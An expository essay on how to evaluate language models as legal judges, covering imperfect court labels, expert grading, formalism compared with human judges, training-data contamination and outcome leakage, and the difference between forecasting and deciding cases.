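For some legal questions, the views of ordinary people are more than a substitute for an expert's, because courts ask what a reasonable person would have thought or done. They do this in contract, accident, criminal and landlord disputes. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What’s “Reasonable”?* (2026) describes a project by the law professor Christopher Buccafusco and the computer scientists Emily Wenger and Nirav Patel that tests whether chatbots make such judgments as people do. The chatbots came close in some areas and showed worrying tendencies in others. For a question like whether a sagging shelf is "reasonably fit", agreement with ordinary people is a better standard than agreement with any single judge's ruling. But the law's reasonable person is partly an ideal, so a court need not accept that driving slightly over the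 speed limit is reasonable, even if most people think it is.

Consistency is the easiest standard to apply because it needs no human judge. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-5-nano to assess copyright infringement under EU law. The model could apply the researchers' written criteria consistently, but the researchers had no independent experts to compare it with. They therefore present the scores as evidence of reliability under those criteria and do not claim that the results agree with legal decisions.

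### Arithmetic for an imperfect answer key

The cost of scoring against fallible rulings can be worked out. Take a case with two possible answers, one of them correct. Let *q* be the probability that the court's recorded answer, called the label, is right, and let *p* be the probability that the model is right. Assume that their errors are independent, so that the model is no more likely to go wrong where the court did. The two agree when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give:

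agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If the labels are right 85% of the time and a model is right 95% of the time, the model agrees with the labels 81.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15). A model that copies every label scores 100% but is right only 85% of the time. A ministry that bought the higher-scoring model would therefore get three times as many mistakes.

Even a perfect model would score only 85% against these labels. So if a model scores more than 85% over a long run, its errors cannot be independent of the courts' errors, and it must be wrong in some of the same cases. This is plausible for a system that learned law largely from courts' writing. If judges in some district habitually disbelieve tenants, a model trained on their decisions may do so too, which will raise its score.

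In the test of 200 consumer disputes, the model matched the court in 180, for a reported score of 90%. Suppose again that the court was wrong in 15% of cases, or 30. The same score could then reflect an accuracy as high as 95% or as low as 75%. If the court was wrong in all 20 cases where the two disagreed, the model was right in 190. If the model was wrong in all 20, it also repeated all 30 of the court's mistakes and was right in only 150.

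Lawyers could remove some of this uncertainty with little effort by reviewing the 20 disagreements and judging which answer was better in each, without knowing which one came from the model. This would show how often the model improved on the court. To find mistakes that the model and the court share, they would also need to review a sample of the 180 matches.

Nobody knows *q* in practice, but a researcher can find an upper limit for it by having randomly drawn pairs of judges from the same bench decide the same cases separately. If each judge is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree in 0.85² + 0.15² of cases, or 74.5%. Equally accurate judges who tend to go wrong in the same cases will agree more often than that. So if pairs agree 74.5% of the time, judges on that bench are right at most 85% of the time. The same calculation gives an upper limit on a model's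 accuracy, based on how often its repeated runs disagree.

A second human judge, as good as the first, would match the first judge's labels 74.5% of the time. That rate is a fairer benchmark for the model than 100%. The model matched 81.5% of the labels, more than the second judge would have.

In theory, labels from panels are more accurate than labels from single judges. If three judges are each right 85% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 94% of the time, and the same model that scored 81.5% against single judges scores 89.5% against the panel. Real panels gain less because their members hear the same advocates and talk to each other. Some researchers score a model's sentences against the mean of many judges' sentences, which reduces individual error further but doesn't remove errors the judges share.

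### When experts grade the answers

Experts can grade an answer that no court has given, including its reasoning as well as its result. Salinas (2026) describes a careful version of this method at Stanford. Law professors wrote short answers to questions from a set of 40, then compared anonymised pairs of answers, one by a colleague and one by a model, and had to choose the one they preferred. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the casebook in this study. Toohey (2026) reports that the 16 professors preferred the model's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons on contract law.

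This is strong evidence that the models write answers contract professors like. It is weaker evidence that the answers are correct, because a forced choice produces a winner even when both answers are wrong or both are right. The questions also came from teaching, where a good answer sets out competing arguments clearly, but a judge has to do that and then decide between them.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* reached a very different result. It tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, on two parts of the examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. One part has 50 multiple-choice questions on public procurement and civil law, and the other gives candidates 120 minutes to write a judgment on a set of facts. Human candidates also face an interview and must have at least five years' experience to apply. The Public Procurement Office, which supports the Chamber's work,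 initiated the research to find out how far such models could help the adjudicators.

The researchers prepared with five past examinations, which gave them 250 questions and five case studies. They tested the models from memory and with retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Their most elaborate system searched earlier rulings, official summaries and a commentary on the procurement statute. The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice test, but none passed the written judgment. The problems the researchers reported included invented material, incorrect citation of provisions and weak argument.

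For scoring, the disagreement between graders is more interesting than the failure. The marks that models gave the written answers often differed from the official examining committee's, and the preliminary scores had also looked fairly good. A developer who relied on automatic marking would therefore have had little warning that a committee would fail every script. According to the study, this matters because the aim in law is to be "always correct", whereas being correct on average is enough for automatic grading.

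Human marks also need interpretation. Salinas's professors did not know which answers came from models. An examiner who does know may mark a model's script more severely, or may check its citations more carefully than a human candidate's, and readers cannot tell which from the mark alone. The Polish committee's marks are open to that doubt unless the scripts were anonymous. A model's ranking also depends on how its raw score is converted to the official scale. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* recalls that early reports had GPT-4 beating the average candidate on the multiple-choice part of the US bar examination, and that later researchers, using a more conservative conversion, placed it nearer the 40th to 60th percentile.

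All three models in the Polish study date from 2025, and later ones may well pass. But the same pattern had already appeared in Brazil, where models passed the multiple-choice stage of the bar examination and then did badly at drafting a pleading. Legal specialists found the drafts incomplete or procedurally deficient. Researchers know most about what models can do on the tasks that are easiest to mark, because multiple-choice questions come with an answer key and drafting needs a grader.

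### Cases with no single correct answer

The agreement formula assumes that a correct answer exists. A hard case may not have one, and then *p* and *q* have no meaning. Suppose sixty out of a hundred competent lawyers would find for Pell and forty for Garside. A model that finds for Pell agrees with the majority, but whether it is right depends on a theory of law that the experiment can't supply.

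In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) offer a method for evaluating models when no single answer is demonstrably correct. They ran six vignette experiments, totaling about 50,000 decisions, to compare GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, some of whom were judges. The experiments concerned the tension between following a rule and doing justice in the particular case.

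This kind of comparison doesn't need an answer key because it measures how much decisions change when a fact changes. Suppose Pell's contract requires complaints within 30 days, and she complained on day 31. In one version she forgot, and in another she was in hospital. If 20% of judges excuse the delay in the first version and 60% in the second, the hospital stay raised their rate by 40 percentage points. If a model never excuses the delay in either version, its rate doesn't change. The comparison shows that the hospital stay affected the judges' decisions but not the model's, though it doesn't show who decided correctly.

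Katz and Zamir found that humans balanced law and equity and the models did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons, and they disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by what was just. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected the humans but had little effect on the models. The models became somewhat less rigid when the researchers told them to consider the sympathy a party deserved or asked them to predict what judges would do, but they remained far more formalistic than the humans.

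This changes what "formalist" can mean when researchers apply it to a model. A formalist judge holds a view about her job and keeps to it when invited to be lenient, but the models went to the opposite extreme as soon as the instruction changed. They seemed to lack a middle position, in which a rule counts heavily but can still be overridden. As a result, whoever writes the court's instructions to the model would be deciding a large part of every case in advance.

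Comparing a model with humans is also difficult because the result depends on which humans are chosen. Spamann and Klöhn's students and judges reacted in opposite ways to the same appeal, so a model could resemble one group while differing sharply from the other. A model that exactly reproduced the judges' 40-point shift would also reproduce anything unwise in it. The method can describe how a model departs from people, but a further argument is needed to show that the departure is a fault.

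Katz and Zamir also found much less noise in the models' decisions than in the humans'. They treat consistency as generally a virtue but also discuss its shortcomings. One shortcoming is that when a model gives the same answer to a hard case a hundred times, its answers don't show that the point is open. When a hundred judges split sixty to forty, the split does show this, and lawyers can take the point to a higher court.

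### Better judging or a law student's rigidity

In the two experiments by Posner and Saran and the six by Katz and Zamir, models kept closer to the stated rule than judges did. People disagree about whether to admire this. In his 2026 lecture, reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" A newspaper column about the first experiment, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, said the judges' result shows either their fallibility or their superior wisdom, and that perhaps the two are the same thing. *Silicon Formalism* ends by asking whether models are becoming better or worse than human judges, without answering.

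One argument for judges following the law is that people need to predict how courts will rule. An insurer setting premiums, or a driver deciding whether to settle, needs to know which state's law a court will apply. Neither can predict that with much confidence if judges follow the law only about half the time, as they did in the experiment when the Wyoming and South Dakota results are combined. Equal treatment is another reason. If two plaintiffs with identical injuries receive different sums because one judge disliked the cap, the plaintiff who got less has a fair complaint. And when judges depart from the law without admitting it, as they apparently did in the war crimes appeal, nobody can contest their real reason because the judgment doesn't include it.

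Defenders of the judges reply that rules are always cruder than the situations they govern. Legislators write a damages cap with typical claims in mind, and someone has to notice when it produces an absurd result. Judges may learn to do this from experience, which would explain why students behave differently. Posner adds that models learn from what he calls the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning that judges publish, and have no access to the motives and institutional pressures behind it. On this view, models are formalistic because judges write formalistic opinions even though they don't decide cases that way.

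Klerman and Spamann's results do not fit well with either side's tendency to treat the judges' departures as all wisdom or all error. Wise departures should occur in the same cases and in the same direction, for reasons the judges could defend in public, while plain errors should be scattered. The lean towards plaintiffs was systematic, and many judges awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap, which looks like a shared idea of fairness. But how sympathetic the parties were made no detectable difference, so the judges were not responding to who deserved the money. Their preference for the law of the place of the accident, in a state that had given up that rule, looks more like habit. Posner also said in his lecture that the judges sometimes made factual or legal errors, which nobody defends as discretion.

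Models that decide cases as law students do could still be useful to judges. Judges employ recent graduates as clerks because they look up the rule and apply it carefully, and a model with the same virtues might be well suited to checking whether a draft judgment has applied the right state's law. The comparison does count against giving a model the final decision when strict application would produce an absurd result, because students apparently lack the judgment to depart from a rule in such cases.

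### Questions that do have an answer

A more radical objection is that in a common law system, where courts develop much of the law case by case, no legally correct outcome exists independently of what judges decide. If so, a score for "following the law" measures nothing, and it makes no sense to say that 61 judges got anything wrong.

The objection goes too far, because some legal questions have correct answers. A Wyoming court has to apply the law of the place of the accident, and everyone in the experiment knew where the accident was. A judge who wants a different result can try to distinguish the rule or argue that a higher court should change it, but she can't say that it already requires the other state's law. Some questions in the Polish examination are even clearer, and their answers don't depend on a theory of adjudication. For example, an appellant in a dispute over supplies or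 services must pay 7,500 złoty if the contract notice appeared in the national bulletin and 15,000 if it appeared in the EU's official journal.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* treats the formal part of the judgment separately. The researchers used models to extract dates, fees and similar details from the description of the case, and fixed instructions then turned those details into that part of the judgment. Each formal point has a definite answer, so ordinary measures of accuracy apply, and a court could find out where a model is safe to use before relying on it. The task was easier partly because the case came from an examination, which states the relevant details clearly and often leaves out irrelevant ones. In a real case, someone would first have to find those details in the file. The researchers also assumed that the appellant had met any formal requirement the examination didn't mention.

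Kieffaber (2025) asks how much of law is like this. In 2024, a US appeal judge used a language model in a case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Kieffaber compares this with the chess champion Garry Kasparov's defeat by the computer Deep Blue, and recalls the worry that everything might turn out to be chess with more squares and more rules. Nobody needs a panel of experts to say who won a chess game, and the fee table is similar. The correct answer to the trampoline question is less clear, although one can at least ask many English speakers what they would call the work.

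Pell's claim raises three kinds of question. The first is whether £1,400 falls within the limit for small claims, which anyone can look up. The second is whether she mentioned the records on the telephone. That has one correct answer, but only Pell and Garside were on the line, and either may honestly misremember. The third is whether a shelf that sags by a centimetre is "reasonably fit", which might have no single correct answer even if a recording of the call turned up. A researcher can confidently score a model's answer to the first question, but whether Pell should get her £1,400 also depends on the other two.

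## Test cases the model may already have seen, and inputs that give away the outcome

A test score is misleading if the model has had access to the answers, even if the answer key is reliable. If a court had already ruled for Ruth Pell and published its judgment, a model could get the result from its training data (contamination) or from a test input prepared from the judgment (outcome leakage).

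Contamination and leakage need different remedies. Rewriting the input can remove leakage but doesn't change what the model has memorised. Testing the model on last week's judgments guards against contamination, but the input can still leak the result because the judge who wrote them already knew it. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) faced both problems in a test on 30 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Early experiments showed that models had memorised cases, especially much-discussed ones. The test therefore used recent cases, which reduced but didn't eliminate overlap with the training data. The statements of fact still came from the court's own published decisions.

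### How much remembered cases add to a score

Let *c* be the share of test cases whose outcome the model remembers, and *a* its accuracy on cases it has never seen. If it answers every remembered case correctly, then:

score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

If a model remembers 40% of the cases and gets 70% of the rest right, it scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82%. For a claim that no court has decided, the relevant figure is 70%. A model that remembers none of the cases and is right 78% of the time would score lower on the test but serve Pell better.

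Remembering 40% of the cases adds only 12 points here, because the model would have got 70% of them right anyway. In general the gain is *c*(1 − *a*), where *c* is the share of cases remembered and *a* is the model's accuracy without memory. A model that is right on 95% of unseen cases gains only two points from remembering the same 40%. A small gain can therefore mean either that the model remembers little or that the test was easy without memory.

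A ministry can use the formula to estimate its model's accuracy on new disputes. The model matched the court in 180 of 200 consumer disputes. If it remembered 40% of them, its accuracy on new disputes is (0.9 − 0.4)/0.6, or 83%, and if it remembered 60%, it is 75%. But the ministry would need to know *c*, the share remembered, and usually only the developer could work that out. The formula also assumes that remembered cases are as easy as the others. Lawyers write most about difficult cases, so the model may remember the ones it would otherwise have got wrong, in which case memory adds more to its score than the formula implies.

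### Published experiments in the training data

Spamann and Klöhn published their war crimes study in 2016, and Klerman and Spamann published the car accident study in 2022, so later models could also have been trained on both articles and on other people's discussion of them. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports the same risk for its own test, which asked models whether something counted as covered and used evaluation data from 2023. Those data could have been in the training material of 14 of the 15 models. The larger models, which the researchers thought were most likely to have been trained on the data, also showed the best correlation.

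It is hard to predict how reading about an experiment would change a model's answers. A model that had read the war crimes study might imitate the judges and favour the sympathetic defendant, or it might have learned to treat that as a mistake. GPT-4o did not behave like the judges, so it didn't copy their results even if it remembered them. Prior reading could more easily explain GPT-5's perfect score in the car accident case, because an article about the experiment can explain which state's law each version calls for. The legal question is simple enough that GPT-5 may well not have needed this help, but we can't tell from the score.

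The problem grows with each publication. *Judge AI* appeared in 2025 and newspapers covered it, so later models may have trained on reports that "AI judges" follow precedent and ignore sympathy. Anyone repeating the experiment would do better to write a new appeal with the same structure.

### Inputs written after the decision

Outcome leakage has a longer history in this field. In 2023, Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Kapoor and colleagues report that only 12 (7%) did so. Many of the others gave a model the text of the final judgment, including the verdict, and then asked it to predict the verdict. The few that forecast decisions had much lower accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues discuss this leakage as a form of contamination, and the two faults are easy to confuse, but more careful handling of training data would not have fixed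 it because the verdict was in the input.

A judgment can reveal its outcome even after the verdict is deleted, because a judge who has already decided will select and word the facts to support the result. Watson and colleagues measured how often this happened in their summaries of UK Employment Tribunal decisions, which a language model had written under instructions to leave out the outcome. For 289 of the 1,128 test claims (25.6%), at least one of two expert annotators found wording that gave the outcome away. Most of the trained classifiers did better on those claims than on the others.

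The researchers then looked inside one of their best models, a simple classifier that weighs 5,000 three-word phrases. The language model DeepSeek picked out 200 phrases that seemed to disclose the result, such as "claimant failed to". The researchers ran the classifier with and without them:

| Version of the classifier | Macro-F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 suspect phrases | 56.07 |
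| Trained on all phrases, suspect ones removed from the test | 60.85 |
| Trained and tested without the suspect phrases | 61.62 |

The law doctoral students who saw the same material scored about 51. A classifier that saw only 200 fragments of judicial prose scored higher, so outscoring the students doesn't require legal reasoning. But removing the fragments before training lowered performance by less than a point. Watson and colleagues conclude that the facts contain real information about who wins and that researchers can use such judgments if they audit them first.

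That conclusion depends on the list of suspect phrases, which is rough. On a sample of 30 phrases, a law professor and a doctoral candidate agreed 73% of the time about whether a phrase leaked the result. DeepSeek agreed with the professor 53% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. The 61.62 may therefore include leakage that the list missed. The list also includes "unauthorised deduction from", which looks like part of the name of a claim about wages, and a claimant would state that before any hearing. Some of the 56.07 may therefore come from legitimate information.

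These figures also come from a phrase-counting classifier. When the researchers asked DeepSeek itself to predict the outcomes, it scored 47 without examples and 54 with five. They did not repeat the masking with DeepSeek, so the study doesn't show how much a language model relies on such phrases.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, ran a masking test on language models, though mostly on easier questions than which party won. The benchmark takes decisions from the public registries of France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania and asks models for facts that the registries record, such as the type of court or the form of the document. A decision usually states these facts near the top. Ovcharov wrote a model-free keyword scan that reads the first 1,500 characters and returns whichever possible answer appears there. It classified 96% of Dutch documents correctly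 by form, while always naming the most common form would have scored 50%. On French court types it scored 84%, against 33% for always naming the most common type.

Ovcharov then masked the giveaway words and put the same questions to the same nine models. The scan's accuracy fell to or below that of always guessing the most common answer in all six affected tasks. Eight of the models lost accuracy significantly in at least four of the six. Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3% on the Dutch documents. Claude Sonnet 5 stayed within a point of its earlier score in five tasks and lost 4.2 points in the other. Before masking, less than a point separated the best and worst models on the Dutch task, so a court could not have used those scores to choose between them. After masking, the gap was nearly 48 points.

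Models don't always use an answer that appears in their input. On the French court-type task, masking the words that gave away the answer lowered the typical model's score by only about a point, although a keyword scan had found the answer in most documents. A keyword scan is a quick way to flag possible leaks, but finding out which models depended on the words requires testing several models with those words masked. After masking, a case number or the name of an office can still point to the answer.

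One task in the benchmark did ask for the outcome. Models received only the facts section of French decisions and chose among seven possible results. The keyword scan did no better than always naming the most common result, which scored 32%, and the best model reached 44%. That is low for a task with no obvious leakage, but 93% of the decisions came from the Cour de cassation, France's highest ordinary court. It reviews points of law, so a statement of facts is a poor basis for predicting its rulings.

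### Looking for contamination from the outside

Searching the training data would check for contamination directly, but developers of commercial models don't disclose that data. Researchers therefore look for the effects of contamination on the model's answers.

The simplest method compares cases from before and after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which was tested on the easiest problems from a coding competition site and solved ten out of ten that predated its cutoff but none of ten recent ones. They regard such a drop as strong evidence of contamination, but don't treat the absence of a drop as evidence against it. A developer may have trained the model on later material, perhaps only because users typed it into a chatbot, and an undisclosed update can move the cutoff without outsiders noticing. A new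 case may also closely resemble hundreds of old ones.

Recent cases may also be harder. Ovcharov checked for this by comparing models with different training cutoffs. All nine scored 0.3 to 3.0 points lower on decisions from 2025 onwards than on those up to 2023. If memory were the reason, models with cutoffs before 2025 should have lost the most. The two with published cutoffs before then, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, lost 2.4 and 2.1 points, in line with the rest, so the newer decisions are probably a little harder.

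Another method is to change the names, which has mostly been done on CaseHOLD, a test from 2021. American judges often follow a citation with a short note giving the cited case's holding, or what it decided. CaseHOLD hides the note and lists five possible holdings, only one of them correct. In *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, Arvin (2025) replaced the case names and citations with fictitious ones. GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and Arvin took this as a sign that the model was not relying on rote memory.

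In October 2026, Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* extended the check to ten newer and older models. A language model rewrote 500 passages, and Demir kept the 406 in which the rewriting had changed little besides the names and citations. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 5.7 points, depending on the model. Deleting the cited case's citation lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

Changing the names in a passage leaves its wording and facts intact, so a model could still recognise it. Pell's case, for example, would still involve an oak bookcase and a collection of vinyl records. Demir therefore says that name-changing tests can show only whether a model's answers depend on recognising the case, not whether the model saw the data.

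Demir also did the reverse, showing the models only the citation. With five options, chance is 20%. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right holding 74.4% of the time, and the much older GPT-4o-mini did so 34.7% of the time. The stronger models have evidently learned a great deal of case law, although a citation also carries some clues. "In re" before a name often indicates a bankruptcy, for example, which alone may rule out a holding about police searches. The citation-only test detects knowledge but doesn't show whether the model uses it when it can read the passage. The name-changing test has the opposite weakness. Gemini scored 88.7% with the full passage and 85.5% with the names changed, so it apparently had little need for its prior knowledge.

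Tax law gave a less reassuring result. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, studied SARA, a public set of tax problems from 2020. They began with a quiz in which a model had to pick out the original wording of a SARA problem from among three reworded versions and "none of the above". Models tend to favour certain positions in a list, so the researchers put the original where the model seldom looked and corrected for chance:

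*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

*p*ₒ is how often the model picks the original, and *p*ₑ is how often it would have picked that position anyway. A model that picks the original 92% of the time, in a position it would otherwise choose 10% of the time, gets a *κ* of 0.91. The results ran from about 25% for GPT-4o to about 92% for Gemini 3 Pro. But recognizing the wording doesn't show that a model remembers the answer. A language model also wrote the alternatives, so a capable model might notice that one option reads as if a person wrote it.

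The researchers therefore made new problems by altering numbers in the cases by up to 30%, altering numbers in the tax rules, or both. A computer program that applied the rules mechanically supplied the new answers. These are some of the results for problems in which the model had to say whether a statement about someone's tax was true:

| Model | Original | Case numbers changed | Rules changed | Both changed |
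|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 86% | 84% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 95% | 83% | 84% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 80% | 81% | 80% |

Most of the newer models' scores dropped from 95–99% to 70–86%. Rewording problems that needed no arithmetic made hardly any difference. When the models only translated the cases into a formal language and the program applied the rules, most newer models' scores also changed little, and GPT-5 stayed at 95% throughout. The models therefore seem to have more trouble applying unfamiliar numbers than reading unfamiliar prose.

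Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination substantially inflates reported performance, while acknowledging that the correlation between quiz results and accuracy doesn't establish a cause. But when only the case or only the rules changed, nine quite different models all scored between 83% and 86%, though their quiz results ranged from roughly 50% to over 90%. If memory were the main explanation, the models most familiar with SARA should have fallen furthest. The new problems may simply be harder. In those with altered cases, false statements differed from the correct tax by only 1–5%, so a rough estimate would not expose them. GPT-4o's steadiness is not a sign of sound reasoning either, because it calculated the exact tax in only about 10% of the original numerical problems.

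Another drawback of synthetic cases for a court is that they work best when the answer can be calculated. A researcher can change Pell's £1,400 to £1,150 and calculate the correct fee, but nobody can calculate what the ruling should be if the shelves sag by two centimetres instead of one.

### Tracing a forecast to its sources

The methods so far compare scores across many cases. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, examine the reasons a model gives for a single forecast. They set a date, tell the model to use only what was public before it, and split its written reasons into separate claims. They then establish when each claim first became public and rerun the forecast with different selections of the claims. A claim's weight, its Shapley value *φ*, is the average change in the forecast when that claim joins the others, taken over every possible order. The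 leakage rate is the share of the total weight that comes from claims dated after the cutoff:

leakage rate = Σ|*φ*ᵢ|*ℓ*ᵢ / Σ|*φ*ᵢ|

The term *ℓ*ᵢ is 1 if claim *i* was not yet public and 0 otherwise. If three claims have weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first was not yet public, the rate is 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

One of their examples is Joyce Hargress's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, after US authorities refused her disability benefits. Zhang and colleagues set the forecast date at 29 December 2017, two months before the court ruled against her. The model, Qwen3.5-35B, put her chances of winning at 0%. All five claims in its reasoning described the court's decision, a leakage rate of 100%. After a checking step removed those claims, the model's reasoning relied on the standard of review and the court's usual deference to officials' findings, and its estimate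 rose to 15%.

Zhang and colleagues treat the first forecast as recall of the known outcome. They may be right, but the model dated the decision 11 January 2018, and the court ruled on 27 February. Courts often uphold such refusals, so the model could also have invented a likely ruling and reported it as fact. Either way, the user gets a completely confident forecast with no basis in the file.

Hargress's appeal was not typical. On 100 US Supreme Court cases, the researchers scored each forecast as 1 minus the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, so always answering 50% earns 0.75. The model scored 0.815 when it was only told the date, and 0.813 when the checking step also removed recent claims. The same step cut performance at ranking shares during the first months of the Covid pandemic from 0.704 to 0.602. Knowledge of a crash helps greatly in ranking shares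 because nothing available beforehand pointed to the crash.

The method can only trace what the model writes down. A model might have memorized that the petitioner won but justify its forecast entirely with old precedents. Every claim would then pass the date check, and the score and leakage rate would barely change.

Web search can leak outcomes that a model could not have learned in training. On general forecasting questions whose answers emerged only after the models' training had ended, models that could search the web with a date limit still drew 17% to 19% of the weight in their reasons from information that was too recent. Date limits can miss such information because page dates are unreliable and publishers edit old pages. In the Supreme Court cases, search raised the leakage rate from 11.7% to 32.5% and improved the score only to 0.835. Anyone who tests a legal assistant on decided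 cases with search switched on should expect it to find some of the rulings.

### Knowing precedent and knowing the result

A model can fairly know earlier rulings on goods that failed at a purpose the customer had mentioned, just as a judge who hears Pell's claim is supposed to. Those rulings exist before the hearing, and either party can cite them while the other argues that they don't apply. But when a court uses the system for real, the ruling in the case at hand doesn't exist yet, so neither party can cite or contest it, and a skill that depends on knowing it won't help the court.

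A useful test of any piece of knowledge is whether a careful judge could have had it on the day of the decision. Precedent, statutes and textbooks then in print pass. A later appeal in the same case fails, as does a commentator's article on why the judge was wrong. A ruling in a different case two years later is more awkward, because it helps a model say what the law requires today but unfairly helps, or sometimes hurts, a model that must reproduce an earlier decision.

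Each CaseHOLD item involves two opinions, an older one and a newer one in which a judge cites it. A model can answer correctly by using ordinary legal knowledge of what the older case decided, or by recalling the exact note the later judge wrote, which would be contamination. Gemini's citation-only score of 74.4% mostly measures legal knowledge, but it can't separate the two, so it isn't proof of contamination.

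Legitimate knowledge can still interfere with how a model reads a case. In another part of the study, Demir replaced the correct holding in 1,670 items with one from a different case and added the option "none of these". The six models that answer in ordinary text still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Demir suggests that this may have more to do with how developers reward answers than with memory. The danger for Pell is that a model trained on many cases about faulty furniture will match hers to the closest one even when none of them applies.

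### How much of a score to discount

Several of the 2026 tests showed little gain from memory. Changing the names in CaseHOLD lowered scores by a few points, recent decisions in five countries were barely harder than old ones, and filtering the Supreme Court forecasts made almost no difference. This is decent evidence against the simplest sceptical view, that legal scores mostly reflect recitation.

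But memory could add little to the scores in most of these tests. In CaseHOLD the passage usually contains enough to identify the holding, and in the registry tasks the document often names its own court. The gain from memory is *c*(1 − *a*), so it must be small where the model does well without memory. The Supreme Court test left more room for a gain, because a model that remembered most of the outcomes and used them would have scored close to 1, but it used only one medium-sized model. Citation-only scores in CaseHOLD and familiarity with SARA both rose steeply from older models to the strongest new ones, so a low gain for Qwen3.5-35B is weak evidence about larger systems.

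Models are also more likely to have seen famous cases. A split decision by a supreme court attracts articles, lectures and student notes, all of which may end up in training data. The 15 appeals that Suttle and Lillis used to test persuadability had published dissents, and a model that had memorized the outcome of an appeal might resist good arguments for the other side. Courts rarely publish rulings on claims the size of Pell's, and hardly anybody writes about them. For routine claims, leakage from the way researchers prepare summaries is therefore probably a bigger worry than contamination, and the reverse is probably true for leading cases.

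A court could test a model on closed files that outsiders haven't read, which is better than estimating how much to discount its score for cases it may have seen. It could take 200 small claims whose judgments never went online and give the model the papers as the parties filed them. Some prediction studies already use only filings made before the outcome, so that the inputs don't give it away. The court would have to use a system whose operator doesn't train on what users submit, or the files would be of no use for testing the next model.

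## Predicting what a court will decide and deciding what the law requires

Suppose a court runs that test on 200 closed small claims, and the model names the winner in 180 of them. Memory and leaks can't explain the result, but it is still unclear what skill the model has shown, because forecasting a ruling and making one are different tasks. A forecaster asks what a particular court will do and may use anything that helps, including the judge's habits and how often such claims fail. A judge asks what the law requires on the facts she finds, and may rely only on considerations the law treats as relevant. A forecast is good if it matches the ruling, while a ruling is good if it is legally correct or, where the law leaves room for disagreement, if the judge can support it with legal reasons.

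Both tasks can produce the answer "judgment for Garside", so counting matches doesn't distinguish them. Changing the wording of the prompt can help tell them apart, since the models Katz and Zamir tested became somewhat less rigid when asked to predict what judges would do.

### A forecaster that reads only the judge's name

In a hypothetical court, two judges share the consumer claims. A clerk assigns half the claims to each judge at random, so both see the same mix. Judge Hale grants 80% of hers and Judge Marsh grants 20% of his. A forecaster who predicts "granted" for every claim before Hale and "refused" for every claim before Marsh will be right 80% of the time without opening a file.

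Now let the same forecaster decide the claims. If *t* is the share of claims that ought to succeed, its answers are legally correct in *t* of Hale's claims and 1 − *t* of Marsh's:

accuracy as a judge = ½*t* + ½(1 − *t*) = ½

The result is 50% whatever *t* is, so a coin would do as well.

A model that decided every claim correctly would also predict the actual rulings less accurately than the forecaster that reads only names. Hale's grant rate is 60 percentage points higher than Marsh's, so if both heard every claim, they would disagree on at least 60% of them, and one of them would be wrong each time. Even if both were right about all the other claims, their average accuracy would be at most 70%. The model would therefore match at most 70% of the actual rulings.

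The forecast is still useful to Ruth Pell. If Marsh is hearing her claim, she might do well to accept an offer of £500. But Marsh could not write in his judgment that the reason her claim fails is that he is the one hearing it.

Models can predict rulings from the judge's identity instead of the law. *The Judge Variable* describes a 2020 experiment by Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling, who predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights from the judges' surnames alone and were right 65% of the time. It also describes a study of asylum decisions by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, in which the judge's identity improved a model's predictions more than the applicant's credibility or the grounds for fearing persecution did. When they kept only six judges with extreme records, the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose from 89.8% to 93.8%. The model predicted better because these judges were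 more predictable, not because it had learned more asylum law.

### Law as a prophecy

Some lawyers would say that the distinction is empty because law is simply what courts do. The best-known statement of this view is *The Path of the Law* (1897), by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. Holmes says that people pay lawyers because judges command the force of the state and clients want to know when they risk facing it. To isolate that question, he imagines a "bad man" who cares nothing for morality but wants to avoid paying damages or going to prison. This man doesn't care about the principles that textbooks derive, only about what the courts are likely to do, and Holmes says he largely agrees with him. For Holmes, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make someone suffer for doing or omitting certain things.

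Pell's right to a refund would then be a forecast that a court will make Tom Garside pay, and if a model forecast such orders accurately, there would be nothing more to know about the right. Holmes might have welcomed such a model, since he expected the future study of law to belong to "the man of statistics and the master of economics".

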